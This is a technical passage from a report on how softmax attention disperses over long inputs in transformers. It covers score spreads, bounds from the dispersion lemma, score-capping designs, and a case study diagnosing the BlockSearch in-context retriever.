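When the competitors have equal scores, the winner's weight $p$ changes with the gap at the same rate as with its own score, $p(1-p)/\theta$. This rate falls from 0.25/θ at $p$ = 0.5 to 0.09/θ at 0.9 and about 0.01/θ at 0.99, and the training signal on the gap shrinks with it. The rate is the same for $p$ and $1-p$, so the signal is just as weak when the right item's weight is 0.01. A saturated head that has selected the wrong item therefore gets little training signal to correct the error.

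Two simplifying assumptions give an estimate of how fast the gap grows: the error falls at a constant rate as $p$ rises, and training acts directly on the gap. Once $p$ is close to 1, the gap Δ grows at a rate proportional to $e^{-\Delta/\theta}$, so it increases as θ times the logarithm of training time. Ten times as much training adds about 2.3θ to the gap, roughly enough to offset ten times as many competitors.

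In a real network the error also stops falling at a constant rate, because the rest of the network is learning too. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2026) analyses a one-layer model in which the query-key part sets the weights and the output-value part turns the weighted average into a prediction. In an idealised version with perpendicular token vectors, the strength of the query-key part grows as the square of log t, where t is training time, and the strength of the output-value part grows as log t. The ratio of the two parts' learning rates affects how sharp attention becomes.

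Researchers trained versions of a model on sequences that mixed informative tokens with tokens common to all classes, and stopped when the error was close to zero. Some versions predicted correctly with little attention weight on the informative tokens. Raising the learning rate of the query-key part moved weight onto those tokens and left accuracy about the same.

A second experiment suggests why. Vashisht and Ramaswamy held the total weight on the informative tokens fixed, trained only the output-value part, and measured how much an extra 0.005 of weight would reduce the error. With separate output and value matrices, as in ordinary transformers, the error was close to zero at a total weight of 0.2, and the benefit of more weight faded quickly from 0.4 upwards. With the two matrices merged into one, the benefit lasted over a wider range. Two models with equal error can therefore differ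 in sharpness, so sharpness has to be measured from the attention itself.

### Spreads in trained language models

Veličković and colleagues measured the spreads of two open-weight Google models from 2024, using a single code file of about 4,000 tokens as the input for both.

| Model | Smallest spread | Largest spread | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 2.28 | 14.78 | 5.69 | 2.05 |
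| Gemma 7B | 0.09 | 32.74 | 5.82 | 2.61 |

The means are well below 9.1, the gap needed for one item among 1,000 to receive a weight of 0.9. This limits the lengths at which a typical head can stay sharp. Some heads reach much larger spreads, so the mean is a poor measure of the sharpest ones.

The paper defines scores as dot products but doesn't specify whether the reported spreads include the usual division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. If they don't, the spreads are smaller in the units used here. The paper also doesn't specify how it combined each head's rows into one figure. The measurements come from one code file, so they can't show how much the spreads vary between inputs.

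Veličković and colleagues suggest two reasons for the modest values but test neither. Errors in the training labels may stop parameters from growing very large, and the training signal may vanish once a head is sharp enough. The vanishing signal could explain why the sharpest heads stop getting sharper, but it is less convincing for heads with a spread of 2 or 3, which never become sharp on long rows. Some of those heads may perform a function that requires a broad average.

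The closest recent figures come from Park and colleagues, who used a five-layer draft model for Qwen3-8B on 30 competition mathematics problems. They took the average score of the top 32 items and subtracted the average score of the rest, weighting each item by its softmax weight within its group. The median differences in the five layers were between 4.4 and 5.3. A row's spread is at least as large as this difference, but the difference itself is neither a gap nor a spread. The figures describe the draft model, not Qwen3-8B itself. For a current model, measuring the spreads is safer than reusing the Gemma figures.

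### Designs that limit the scores

Many developers limit the size of attention scores, mainly to keep training stable. If scores grow too fast, a head's entropy can fall to nearly zero early in training, which is called entropy collapse. The head then gets almost no training signal on most rows and an abrupt one on rows with close scores. Suppose a row has two items, and the first item's lead in score changes from +0.01 to −0.01. At θ = 1, its weight moves from 0.5025 to 0.4975. At θ = 0.002, equivalent to multiplying the scores by 500, its weight drops from 0.993 to 0.007.

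*Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) measured this sensitivity in the 2019 model GPT-2 by slightly shifting the scores in all 144 heads and recording how much the attention weights changed. The strongest response grew roughly as 1/θ at temperatures θ below 0.1, and was about a hundred times smaller at θ = 1 and above. The paper advises against temperatures of 0.1 or less.

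Their theoretical limit of 1/(4θ) is correct for the response of one weight p to its own score, since p(1−p) is at most 1/4. But they state it for the whole set of weights, where it is too low by a factor of two. With two tied items, raising one score and lowering the other moves both weights, and the combined response reaches 1/(2θ).

One of three common ways to limit scores is to normalise queries and keys, rescaling each to a fixed length before taking the dot product. The score is then a constant $g$ times the cosine of the angle between them, so it lies between $-g$ and $g$. The model may learn $g$, or the designer may fix it.

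A soft cap replaces each score $s$ with $c \tanh(s/c)$, which hardly changes small scores and keeps all scores between $-c$ and $c$. It preserves their order but squeezes high scores together. With $c = 10$, scores of 20 and 10 become 9.6 and 7.6, and the gap shrinks from 10 to 2.0. If 999 other positions have the lower score, the weight on the top-scoring position falls from 0.96 to 0.008.

Clipping can mean capping scores at a threshold, which turns all scores above it into ties and removes their training signal. It can also mean shrinking the query and key matrices during training whenever the largest score exceeds a threshold. This preserves the order of the scores and reduces all gaps in the same proportion.

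The cost in sharpness follows from the range that remains. Mudarisov and colleagues show that with $n$ items no weight can exceed

$$\frac{1}{n}\exp\left(\frac{2\|q\|\|k\|}{T}\right),$$

where T is the number that divides the bare dot product, usually $\sqrt{d_k}$, and $\|k\|$ is the largest key norm. The exact maximum is slightly lower. If every score has to lie between $-B$ and $B$, the largest possible weights at θ = 1 are:

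| Limit B | Competitors at −B, 1,000 items | Competitors at −B, 100,000 items | Competitors at 0, 1,000 items | Competitors at 0, 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.00007 | 0.003 | 0.00003 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.999998 | 0.9998 | 0.96 | 0.18 |

The columns with competitors at 0 are usually more realistic, because unrelated vectors with many entries tend to be nearly perpendicular. Normalising queries and keys to length 1 without a scale factor corresponds to B = 1 even before any division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, and makes a sharp choice impossible on all but very short rows. A limit well above the scores a model uses barely restricts the model. For instance, a soft cap at 50 allows a spread of nearly 100, about three times the largest spread in Gemma 7B.

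### Selecting several items at once

Mudarisov and colleagues also ask how well a head can separate selected tokens from the rest. They select the N tokens with the largest weights, multiply each token's vector by its weight, and add up the results. A selected token counts as distinguishable if its weighted vector is closer to this sum than any unselected token's is.

When GPT-2 processed *War and Peace*, the share of distinguishable tokens fell until N reached about 16, then levelled off between 70% and 85%. Mudarisov and colleagues conclude that a head can't cleanly separate more than about four fifths of the tokens it selects. Their theoretical bounds assume that token vectors are spread evenly over a sphere, which may not be true of real token vectors.

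They also compared the selected tokens with random groups of the same size, using the total distance from the sum to the weighted vectors of all unselected tokens. Once the group exceeded about 6% of the input, the measured distances were no longer statistically distinguishable from those expected for random groups. I find this less informative than the count of distinguishable tokens, because the total distance covers fewer tokens as the group grows and reaches zero when every token is selected, whatever the weights.

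Neither result prevents a head from putting nearly all its weight on one token. When N = 1, the sum is the selected token's own weighted vector, so the distance between them is zero and the token always counts as distinguishable. The 70–85% figure applies to heads that must select several tokens at once.

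## Predicting the length at which attention disperses

A head's spread limits how long its input can get before a sharp choice becomes impossible. If the spread stays below a fixed number while the input grows, every item's weight falls towards zero. Veličković and colleagues call this effect dispersion and proved it in their paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. Many heads lose their sharpness long before the input reaches that length, but some models still give the right answer after their attention has dispersed.

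### The dispersion lemma

Suppose that every score in a row of $n$ items lies between $m$ and $M$, so that the spread is at most δ = M − m. In the softmax formula for item $k$, the numerator is at most $e^{M/\theta}$. The denominator is a sum of $n$ terms, each at least $e^{m/\theta}$. Therefore

$$\alpha_k \le \frac{e^{M/\theta}}{n\,e^{m/\theta}} = \frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta/\theta}.$$

Using the smallest possible numerator and the largest possible denominator gives the lower bound, so

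$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-\delta/\theta} \;\le\; \alpha_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta/\theta}.$$

By Lemma 2.1 of Veličković and colleagues, a head can raise or lower an item's share from the uniform 1/n by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\theta}$. For a spread δ of 3 at θ = 1, the factor is about 20. With four items, the resulting upper bound on a weight is above 1 and so has no effect, but with 1,000 items it is about 0.02.

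The entropy bound follows in one step. The upper bound on the weights means that $-\ln \alpha_k$ is at least $\ln n - \delta/\theta$ for every item, and the entropy is a weighted average of these numbers. Hence

$$H \ge \ln n - \frac{\delta}{\theta}.$$

Since the entropy cannot exceed ln n, the ratio of the entropy to ln n tends to 1 as the input grows. *DashAttention* (2026), a paper on sparse attention, defines dispersion by this growth of the entropy. The lower bound on the entropy is loose at moderate lengths. For 1,000 items with a spread of 5.69 at θ = 1, the bound is 1.2, but the lowest entropy such a row can have is 3.9, which occurs when 16 items tie for the highest score and the rest tie for the lowest.

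### Why the spread stays bounded at every depth

The lemma needs limits $m$ and $M$ that hold at every length. Theorem 2.2 of Veličković and colleagues supplies them for transformers with a finite vocabulary and continuous layers. The proof follows the vectors upwards through the network:

1. A finite vocabulary has finitely many input vectors, so all of them fit inside a ball of fixed radius, however long the text.
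2. A feedforward network applies one continuous function to each vector separately. A continuous function maps a compact set (one that is closed and bounded) to another compact set. The new set may be larger, but its size doesn't depend on $n$.
3. An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so the average lies inside the smallest convex region that contains the values. Adding more items can't push it outside.
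4. The network has a fixed number of layers, so repeating steps 2 and 3 leaves the vectors at every depth within some fixed radius.
5. Queries and keys are continuous functions of these vectors, so their lengths have fixed limits $R_q$ and $R_k$. Every score then lies between $-R_qR_k/\sqrt{d_k}$ and $R_qR_k/\sqrt{d_k}$.

Because the scores are bounded, the lemma applies to every head that attends to the whole input. For any small number ε, all of the head's weights are below ε once $n$ exceeds $e^{\delta/\theta}/\varepsilon$. The proof relies on heads averaging their values. If they added them up instead, $n$ vectors of length 1 could produce a vector of length $n$, and the next layer's scores could grow with $n$.

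The theorem's layers have no residual connections, which in a real transformer add a layer's input to its output. The conclusion still holds with them, because the sum of two bounded vectors is bounded. It usually holds with position information too. Sine and cosine position embeddings stay between −1 and 1, and rotary position encoding rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions, which doesn't change their lengths. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026) derives the corresponding result for this case: if the scores stay between −B and B, no weight among $t$ items exceeds $e^{2B}/t$.

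The theorem guarantees that a bound exists, but not that it is small. Veličković and colleagues point out that a limit derived from the largest number a computer format can represent would be useless. Scores can't grow forever, but they may keep growing over the lengths used in practice. *Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?* (2026) proves a similar result for bounded scores and warns that it is "not a theorem about all trained transformer logits". The result covers heads whose score gap between relevant and distant items doesn't widen as distant items accumulate.

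Dispersion in one layer can cause dispersion in the next. In a network without residual connections or a causal mask, a fully dispersed layer gives every position the same average vector. The next layer's keys are then identical, so the spread of its logits is zero and its attention is uniform at any length. Residual connections prevent this collapse by keeping the positions different, and later query and key matrices can enlarge the remaining differences. A causal mask also helps keep positions different, since early positions attend to few items. In ordinary language models, therefore, the length at which one layer disperses is not enough to predict the length at which the next will.

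### The half-weight length

To turn the lemma into a prediction, take the most favourable row that a spread of δ allows, with one item at the top and all the others at the bottom. This is the earlier case of equally scored competitors, with a gap of δ, so the winner keeps at least half the weight only as long as

$$n \le 1 + e^{\delta/\theta}.$$

For a target weight $p$ other than one half, the exponential has an extra factor of $(1-p)/p$. The limits below are for θ = 1 and use a round spread of 10 and the smallest, mean and largest spreads in Gemma 2B.

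| Spread | Longest input for a weight of 0.5 | Longest input for a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.28 | 10 | 2 |
| 5.69 | about 300 | 33 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 2,400 |
| 14.78 | 2.6 million | 290,000 |

The predicted length grows exponentially with the spread δ, so overstating δ by 1 multiplies the prediction by about 2.7. If the published Gemma spreads leave out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, attention disperses at far shorter lengths than predicted here.

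All of these lengths are upper limits because they assume that every competitor has the lowest score in the row, when in practice some score higher. If a head with a spread of 14.78 has scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the winner might be 7.39 above the mean and the lowest item 7.39 below it. The competitors near the top then supply most of the denominator, and the winner drops below half the weight at a little over 200 items instead of 2.6 million.

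The quantity F from the previous section, which replaces the real competitors with equally scored ones, gives a better forecast. At θ = 1, the winner's weight is exactly one half when $n = 1 + e^{F}$. This forecast assumes that the items added in a longer input resemble those already measured and that the winner's score stays the same. The ceiling assumes only that the spread is no larger at the longer length. A spread measured on a short text may be too small, because a longer text is more likely to contain an unusually high or low score.

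Half the weight is a natural threshold because below it, the other positions can together outweigh the top-scoring one if their values all have the opposite sign. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) analyses a hand-built one-layer model that shows this exactly. The model classifies strings of 0s and 1s by whether they start with a 1. Its head gives the first symbol a score of $c$ and every other symbol a score of 0, and each 1 counts as +½ and each 0 as −½ in the output. For a string of length $n$ that starts with a 1 and continues with only 0s, the answer is right if the first symbol gets more than half the weight, which requires $c > \ln(n-1)$. In a longer string, the 0s outweigh the first symbol and the answer is wrong. If the later symbols are a mixture of 0s and 1s, they partly cancel, and the model can stay correct at greater lengths.

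### Finding the largest of 16,384 items

Veličković and colleagues tested the effect on max retrieval, the task of naming the class of the highest-priority item. They had also tracked the bound on the spread on this task. They drew the priorities uniformly between 0 and 1 and the classes at random from ten, so random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

Small feedforward networks turn each item, and a random query that has no bearing on the answer, into vectors with 128 entries. A single softmax head takes a weighted average of the item vectors, and another small network predicts the class from that average. No residual connection bypasses the head, so the output network receives information about the items only through this average. Training ran for 100,000 steps, each on a batch of 128 sets. All sets in a batch had the same size, drawn from 5 to 16 items to make the model more robust to later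 changes in size.

The researchers then tested the trained model on larger sets without changing its parameters. The accuracies are averages over ten random seeds.

| Items | Accuracy | Expected distance between the top two priorities |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 0.059 |
| 32 | 97.1% | 0.030 |
| 64 | 94.3% | 0.015 |
| 128 | 89.7% | 0.0078 |
| 256 | 81.3% | 0.0039 |
| 512 | 70.1% | 0.0019 |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 0.00098 |
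| 2,048 | 35.7% | 0.00049 |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 0.00024 |
| 8,192 | 15.7% | 0.00012 |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 0.00006 |

Accuracy falls gradually as the sets grow. The model still gets most answers right at 1,024 items, 64 times its largest training size, but is close to guessing at 16,384. Plots of the head's weights for 32 sets show attention concentrated on the largest item when the sets have 16 items and spreading out as they double in size. Lowering the temperature according to the row's entropy raised accuracy at 16,384 items only to 14.0%.

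The third column is calculated from the way the priorities were drawn, not measured in the experiment. Among $n$ numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected distance between the largest and the second largest is $1/(n + 1)$. In larger sets, the nearest competitors are therefore closer to the winner, and there are also more competitors. The lemma concerns the number of competitors, but the fall in accuracy reflects both changes, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

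A simple calculation shows how much the closeness can matter. If the score rises linearly with the priority, from 0 to 5.69, and the priorities are evenly spaced 1/(n + 1) apart, the winner's weight falls below half at eight items. The ceiling for the same spread is about 300 items. To give the largest of 16 such priorities a weight of 0.9, the line would have to run from 0 to about 39.

The network can do better by learning a curve that is steep near 1, where the largest priorities lie. But if the slope there is $L$, about $n/L$ items score within one point of the winner, so the winner's weight still shrinks roughly as $L/n$.

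*Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* treats this loss of separation as a limit in its own right. It defines a head's "discrepancy" as the largest gap between the head's top two scores on inputs of a given length, a measure that does not involve softmax. If the discrepancy is zero, no temperature can make the head single out the right item. The paper proves upper bounds on the discrepancy for its hand-built models.

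The decline is also slow because the leaked weight is spread over ten classes and doesn't all go to one wrong class. If it were spread evenly, the winner's small extra weight would still favour the right class well past the half-weight length. But random classes are never perfectly balanced. With $n$ equally weighted competitors, the share of any one class varies by chance with a standard deviation of $0.3/\sqrt{n}$, which shrinks more slowly than the winner's weight. At 16,384 items this deviation is 0.0023, and the winner would need 38 times the average weight to match it.

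### From small weights to wrong answers

Small weights don't by themselves prove that a model must make mistakes. Veličković and colleagues supply that step in Corollary B.1. The model has one softmax head followed by a continuous classifier, and its task is to name the highest-ranked token in the input. Let token $a$ rank above token $b$, and give the model one copy of $a$ and $n-1$ copies of $b$. If $f(a)$ and $f(b)$ are the two tokens' value vectors and α is the weight on $a$, the head outputs

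$$\alpha f(a) + (1-\alpha) f(b).$$

By the lemma, α approaches zero as the input grows, so the output for the first input approaches $f(b)$. An input that contains only copies of $b$ produces exactly $f(b)$ at any length. The correct answers are $a$ for the first input and $b$ for the second. If the classifier scores one class above the others at $f(b)$, then by continuity it also does so near $f(b)$. Beyond some length, the classifier therefore gives both inputs the same answer, which is wrong for one of them.

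The published proof uses rounding to find that length. It treats α as zero once α is smaller than machine epsilon, the relative spacing between neighbouring floating-point numbers. For a spread of 5.69, this happens at about 38,000 items in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, and at about 2.5 billion in the standard 32-bit format. Rounding is the weaker part of the argument, because if an entry of $f(b)$ is exactly zero, floating-point arithmetic can keep a contribution from $a$ that is much smaller than epsilon. The argument from continuity still holds in that case, but the length at which the error appears depends on how close $f(b)$ is to the boundary between classes.

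The same two inputs still end up with the same answer even when the winner's weight declines more slowly. In Remark B.3, it falls as (log n)/n while the other weights fall as 1/n.

The corollary does depend on $a$ being rare. Suppose an input contains $r$ copies of the winning token, all with the top score. Their combined weight can stay above one half as long as

$$\frac{r}{n} \ge \frac{1}{1+e^{\delta/\theta}},$$

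provided the other items all have the lowest score. For a spread of 5.69 that is a share of 0.34%. If 1% of a million items are copies of the winner, each copy gets a weight of only 0.000075, but together they get 0.75, and since they carry the same value the output is the same as if one item had that weight. In a long random list of digits, about a tenth of the items are 9s, so a head looking for the largest digit need not fail. *Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?* proves the opposite case: if the number of relevant items stays fixed while the distant ones multiply, the distant ones end up with nearly all the weight.

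Other tasks never need a large weight on any item. Yang and colleagues, in their work on simulating hard attention, mark the first token of a string with a head that attends equally to every token up to the current position. The values alternate between 1 and −1. Their average is 1 at the first position and at most 1/3 at every later one, so a feedforward network can turn it into an exact 1 or 0 at any length.

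Veličković and colleagues argue in Remark B.2 that residual connections don't avoid the effects of dispersion either. A residual connection carries each token's own vector past a dispersed head, but the information stays at that token's position. Some head still has to move it to the position that produces the answer, and if every such head has dispersed, the information arrives too weak to use.

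Their example for left-to-right models needs a correction. They place the odd token $a$ at the end of the input, where the model produces its answer, so a residual connection can carry it to the output without attention. Moving $a$ one place earlier fixes the argument, because $a$ can then reach the last position only through an attention head.

### Right answers with little confidence

Attention can disperse and still leave a trace of the right answer in the output. The theorem that limited the simulations of hard attention earlier in this report puts a size on that trace. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that exchanging one input symbol changes the output at the last position by at most a constant times 1/n, provided the exchanged symbol is not the last one. (The journal version appeared in 2020.)

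Hahn's proof compares two inputs that differ only at position $i$, layer by layer. At position $i$, the difference can stay large because the residual connection preserves it. The change reaches every other position only through attention. If the scores lie between −A and A, the weight on the changed symbol is at most $e^{2A}/(n-1)$, so the difference at the other positions is of order 1/n. In the next layer, the large difference at position $i$ again gets a weight of order 1/n, and the differences elsewhere are already of order 1/n, so the total is still of order 1/n. The written proof omits the fact that the attention weights also change with the symbol, but including this affects only the constant.

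That constant can be very large. For a single layer with one head and scores between −5 and 5, the bound drops below the original change in the input only after about 1.9 billion tokens. The constant grows exponentially with the number of layers. Hahn stresses that the result concerns behaviour as inputs grow without limit and does not necessarily show a practical limitation at the lengths of ordinary language.

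The theorem also limits confidence rather than accuracy. In one of Hahn's examples, the task is to decide whether a string contains an even number of 1s, so changing any symbol changes the answer. On long strings, such a change hardly affects the output, so a smooth output layer must give both answers nearly equal probabilities. It can still give the right answer a slightly higher probability. According to Hahn, proving equally strong limits on accuracy for soft attention would settle a major open problem in computational complexity.

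Chiang and Cholak showed that the right answer can in fact stay ahead at every length. Their hand-built model for odd and even counts has two layers:

1. In the first layer, uniform attention computes the share of 1s, $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of 1s. A feedforward network then marks position $k$ with the value 1/n and gives all other positions 0.
2. In the second layer, one head leans towards odd positions and another towards even positions. The model subtracts the second head's average of the marks from the first head's.

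If $n$ is even, the final score is $2\tanh(c)/n^2$ when $k$ is odd and $-2\tanh(c)/n^2$ when $k$ is even, where the constant $c$ sets how strongly the heads favor some positions over others. With $c = 1$ and $n = 1{,}000$, a string with an odd number of 1s gets a score of 0.0000015, and the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5000004. In a test on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, the model made no mistakes, even though its confidence was barely above 50%.

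This doesn't contradict Corollary B.1, which assumes that classes don't tie. Here, the output approaches the boundary between the two classes as the string grows. Veličković and colleagues consider exact ties rare in trained classifiers because of rounding errors, but a hand-built model can be designed to approach one.

### What layer normalisation can restore

Layer normalisation can amplify a tiny but correct score. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by $\sqrt{\text{variance} + \epsilon}$, where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Chiang and Cholak add a layer that writes the final score $s$ into a vector as $(s, -s, 0, \dots, 0)$. With $d$ entries, the mean is 0 and the variance is $2s^2/d$. If ε is zero, normalisation turns $s$ into $\sqrt{d/2}$ or $-\sqrt{d/2}$, depending only on its sign. Multiplying the result by a large enough number then makes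 the model arbitrarily confident at every length.

A positive ε caps the amplification at $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$. For the common value of $10^{-5}$, the cap is a factor of 316, which raises the score of 0.0000015 to about 0.0005 and the probability of the right answer to only 0.5001. In Chiang and Cholak's experiments, normalisation with a positive ε improved confidence, but the improvement faded as strings got longer.

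Their model is also very hard to find by training. In their experiments, standard transformers of the same shape failed to learn the task under every setting. When they varied the one parameter that computes $k/n$ slightly around its correct value, the error oscillated so fast that gradient descent would have had little chance of finding the solution. The fact that a network can represent a correct answer on long inputs is therefore little evidence that a trained network will give one.

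In *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2025) propose normalisation as a practical remedy. Their task is to list the tokens that do not occur in the input, with equal probability for each. They prove that a one-layer model with uniform attention can generalise from inputs of one and two tokens to any length, under a condition on how strongly tokens affect the output. However, the margin between missing and present tokens shrinks as the input grows. A margin of C on the short inputs guarantees a margin of only 2C/s at length $s$.

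Normalising the head's output is meant to cancel the factor $1/s$. Zsámboki and colleagues report that it helped models on inputs longer than those in training, but in their hand-built model it cancels only part of the decline. The sum of $s$ perpendicular value vectors has a length proportional to $\sqrt{s}$, so after normalisation each token's contribution still shrinks as $1/\sqrt{s}$.

Normalisation also amplifies everything in the vector by the same factor. It works in Chiang and Cholak's model because the competitors' contributions are zero or cancel exactly. In max retrieval, the vector contains both the winner's contribution and the chance imbalance among the competitors' classes, and enlarging both doesn't make the winner easier to recognise.

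### What escapes the theorem

Each assumption in the proof corresponds to a way round the result.

- **Unbounded scores.** If the winner's lead can grow with the input, as position embeddings that grow with $n$ allow, the lemma no longer applies. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* studies a penalty that multiplies an item's share by $(1+d)^{-c}$ at distance $d$. With $c = 2$ and otherwise equal scores, the current token keeps at least 61% of the weight at any length. With $c = 1$ its weight still falls, to 13% at 1,000 items and 7% at a million. The penalty protects nearby items only, so it doesn't help a head find a winner far back in the text.
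- **A temperature that depends on length.** If 1/θ equals $c \ln n$, the lemma's upper bound becomes $n^{c\delta-1}$, which no longer shrinks once $c$ is at least 1/δ. A sharp choice becomes possible at any length, though the right item still needs the highest score.
- **Fewer items.** Local attention restricts each head to a window, and the number of items stops growing once the window is full. Applying softmax to only the $k$ highest scores keeps the entropy below $\ln k$, and *DashAttention* shows that this operation doesn't disperse. Averaging the weights of several full softmax heads doesn't help, because the average has at least the average of their entropies. Veličković and colleagues add that even a local head can fail if its window holds more items than it saw in training.
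- **Hard attention.** At zero temperature the bound has no meaning, and the highest-scoring item keeps all the weight, whether or not it is the right one.
- **Weights that don't have to sum to 1.** Sigmoid attention, for example, gives each item a weight that doesn't depend on the others, so additional items don't reduce it. Veličković and colleagues warn that ranking items becomes harder without the shared denominator.
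- **Discontinuous layers.** A step function can turn an arbitrarily small difference into a full one, which breaks the argument in Corollary B.1. It need not stop the dispersion itself. If the layer's outputs stay bounded, the scores do too, and every weight still falls as 1/n. The same is true of layer normalisation with ε set to zero.

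## Checking whether a failure on long inputs comes from dispersion

When a model answers correctly on short inputs but wrongly on long ones, dispersion is one of at least four possible causes. The right item may no longer have the largest score. It may still have the largest score but get too little weight, as dispersion predicts. The position encoding may fail at distances that never occurred in training. Or the attention may work as before, but a later layer may turn its output into a wrong answer.

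### Measurements that separate the causes

| Cause | Right item has the largest score | Its share of the attention output | Short input with the positions of a long one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong item has the largest score | no | low | works |
| Dispersion | yes | low | works |
| Position encoding | yes or no | usually low | fails |
| A later layer | yes | as on short inputs | works |

In dispersion, the right item still has the highest attention score, but lower-scoring items take weight away from it. In a wrong choice, another item scores higher. Either way, the right item contributes little to the attention output. If it still contributes a large share, the failure is in a later layer, where the model receives the item's content but misuses it.

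Position encoding affects the scores, so it can cause either a wrong ranking or a small weight. To test whether it is responsible, an experimenter can keep the items of a short input but spread their position numbers over the range of a long one. If the model now fails, the number of items can't be the reason. Conversely, if a model fails on many items whose position numbers all lie in the trained range, unfamiliar positions can't be the reason.

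### A retriever tested far beyond its training size

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took most of these measurements on one model, their BlockSearch, in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* BlockSearch is a retriever built from Qwen3-0.6B, an open-weight model with 600 million parameters and 28 layers. It receives a collection of documents followed by a search query, and must output the four-digit code of the document that answers the query. They trained it with 256 documents at a time and tested it with 500 to 10,000. The largest collection is about a million tokens long.

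In this design, position numbers restart at each document and the query always starts at position 300, so adding documents introduces no new positions. This is the reverse of the position experiment, and it rules out unfamiliar positions as the cause. The tokens of each document also attend only to that document, so its keys don't depend on the rest of the collection.

The codes are random because a model trained on 256 documents numbered in order, as in earlier retrievers, has never had to output most of the numbers it needs for 5,000. On MS MARCO, a set of web search queries and passages, a version with ordered numbers had the right document among its top five answers for 7.8% of queries with 5,000 documents. A version with random codes and otherwise the same training reached 29.2%. Much of that difference probably comes from producing the answer, since both versions face the same number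 of competitors.

The task itself also gets harder as the collection grows. Every MS MARCO collection contains the right documents for all 400 test queries. The full collection adds 24 hard negatives per query (wrong documents chosen because they resemble an answer), and smaller collections include a random selection of these. A collection of N documents therefore contains an average of (N − 400)/400 hard negatives per query, which is 0.25 at 500 documents and 24 at 10,000. As in the max-retrieval experiment, the competitors become more numerous and closer.

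Testing a dense retriever gives a rough idea of how much the closer competitors contribute to the failure. A dense retriever encodes the query and each document as single vectors and compares the query with each document separately, so extra documents can't take weight from the right one. Gollapudi and colleagues trained one from the same base model and on the same data as BlockSearch. Its recall on MS MARCO (the percentage of queries for which its first answer is right) still fell from 95.5% at 500 documents to 20.2% at 10,000, while BlockSearch's fell from 95.8% to 0.2%.

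Harder collections could thus explain most of the fall on MS MARCO, leaving a difference of 20 points. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the dense retriever still reaches 79.5% at 10,000 documents, while BlockSearch reaches 0.5%. The HotpotQA results are stronger evidence that BlockSearch has a problem of its own, but nearly all the measurements inside the model use MS MARCO.

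### From the scores to the answer

The main measurements come from layer 19, counting from 0. With 500 documents, this is where a probe first finds the model strongly favouring one first digit for the code. Gollapudi and colleagues compare three things:

1. **Ranking.** A document's score in a head is the highest score of any of its tokens. The looser test asks whether at least one of the layer's 16 heads scores the right document above all others. The stricter test adds up the 16 heads' scores first.
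2. **Share of the output.** The layer's attention output is a sum over tokens, so it splits exactly into a vector from the right document and a vector from everything else. The share is the length of the first vector divided by the length of the whole output.
3. **Answer.** The model either outputs the right code or doesn't.

| Documents | Some head ranks the right one first | Its share of the output | Size of the output | Right code |
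|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 98% | 0.91 | 47.5 | 95.8% |
| 2,500 | 51% | 0.19 | 43.0 | 43.8% |
| 5,000 | 33% | 0.06 | 36.9 | 18.8% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 0.01 | 30.3 | 0.2% |

The paper is inconsistent about the ranking. In its main results table, some head ranks the right document first for at least 99.8% of MS MARCO queries at every size, but the text describes a fall to 8%. The figures above follow the text because the abstract and introduction also describe a weakening signal.

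The size of the output falls by only 36% between 500 and 10,000 documents, while the right document's share falls by a factor of about 130. Content from other documents replaces it, rising from a share of 0.28 to 0.87. The share from the opening token that all documents have in common, which many heads use as an attention sink, rises only from 0.21 to 0.35. The shares don't add up to 1 because the vectors point in different directions. Layer 19 already passes on very little from the right document, so a failure in later layers can't be the whole explanation.

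The ranking limits how many failures dispersion in this layer can explain. At 5,000 documents, the model outputs the right code for only 18.8% of queries, and some head ranks the right document first for 33%. So the cases in which some head ranks the right document first and the model still fails make up between 14% and 33% of queries. At 10,000 documents, such cases make up about 8%. For the other 92%, no head in layer 19 gives the right document the largest score.

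Even these figures overstate how well the network can pick out the right document, because the rest of the network gets no label showing which of the 16 heads is right. Adding up the heads' scores puts the right document first for 98% of queries at 500 documents, 6% at 5,000 and none at 10,000.

A second BlockSearch model, trained from the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2, shows the same pattern. In its layer 23, the share falls from 0.64 to below 0.005, while the output keeps more than half its size.

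Gollapudi and colleagues tested Gemini-3-flash, a Google model, without training it on the task. Its recall on MS MARCO fell from 95.0% to 16.2% over the same range. This drop is consistent with dispersion but can't confirm it, because the model's public interface doesn't expose its attention. Its results also stay within about four points of the dense retriever's at every size, so larger collections being harder to search could account for nearly all of the decline.

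### More documents or lower contrast

The identity from Park and colleagues, which separates the contrast F from the number of competitors, shows how much of the lost weight comes from each. Between two lengths, the log-odds of the weight change by

$$\Delta \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \Delta F - \ln\frac{C_{\text{long}}}{C_{\text{short}}},$$

where C is the number of competitors. Gollapudi and colleagues make the same split for the six heads in layer 19 that carry the retrieval signal. Between 500 and 10,000 documents, the right document's weight in these heads falls from 0.82 to 0.0018, a drop of 7.94 in log-odds. Having twenty times as many documents explains ln 20 = 3.00 of this. The remaining 4.94 is lost contrast. If only the number had grown, the right document would have kept about a fifth of the weight.

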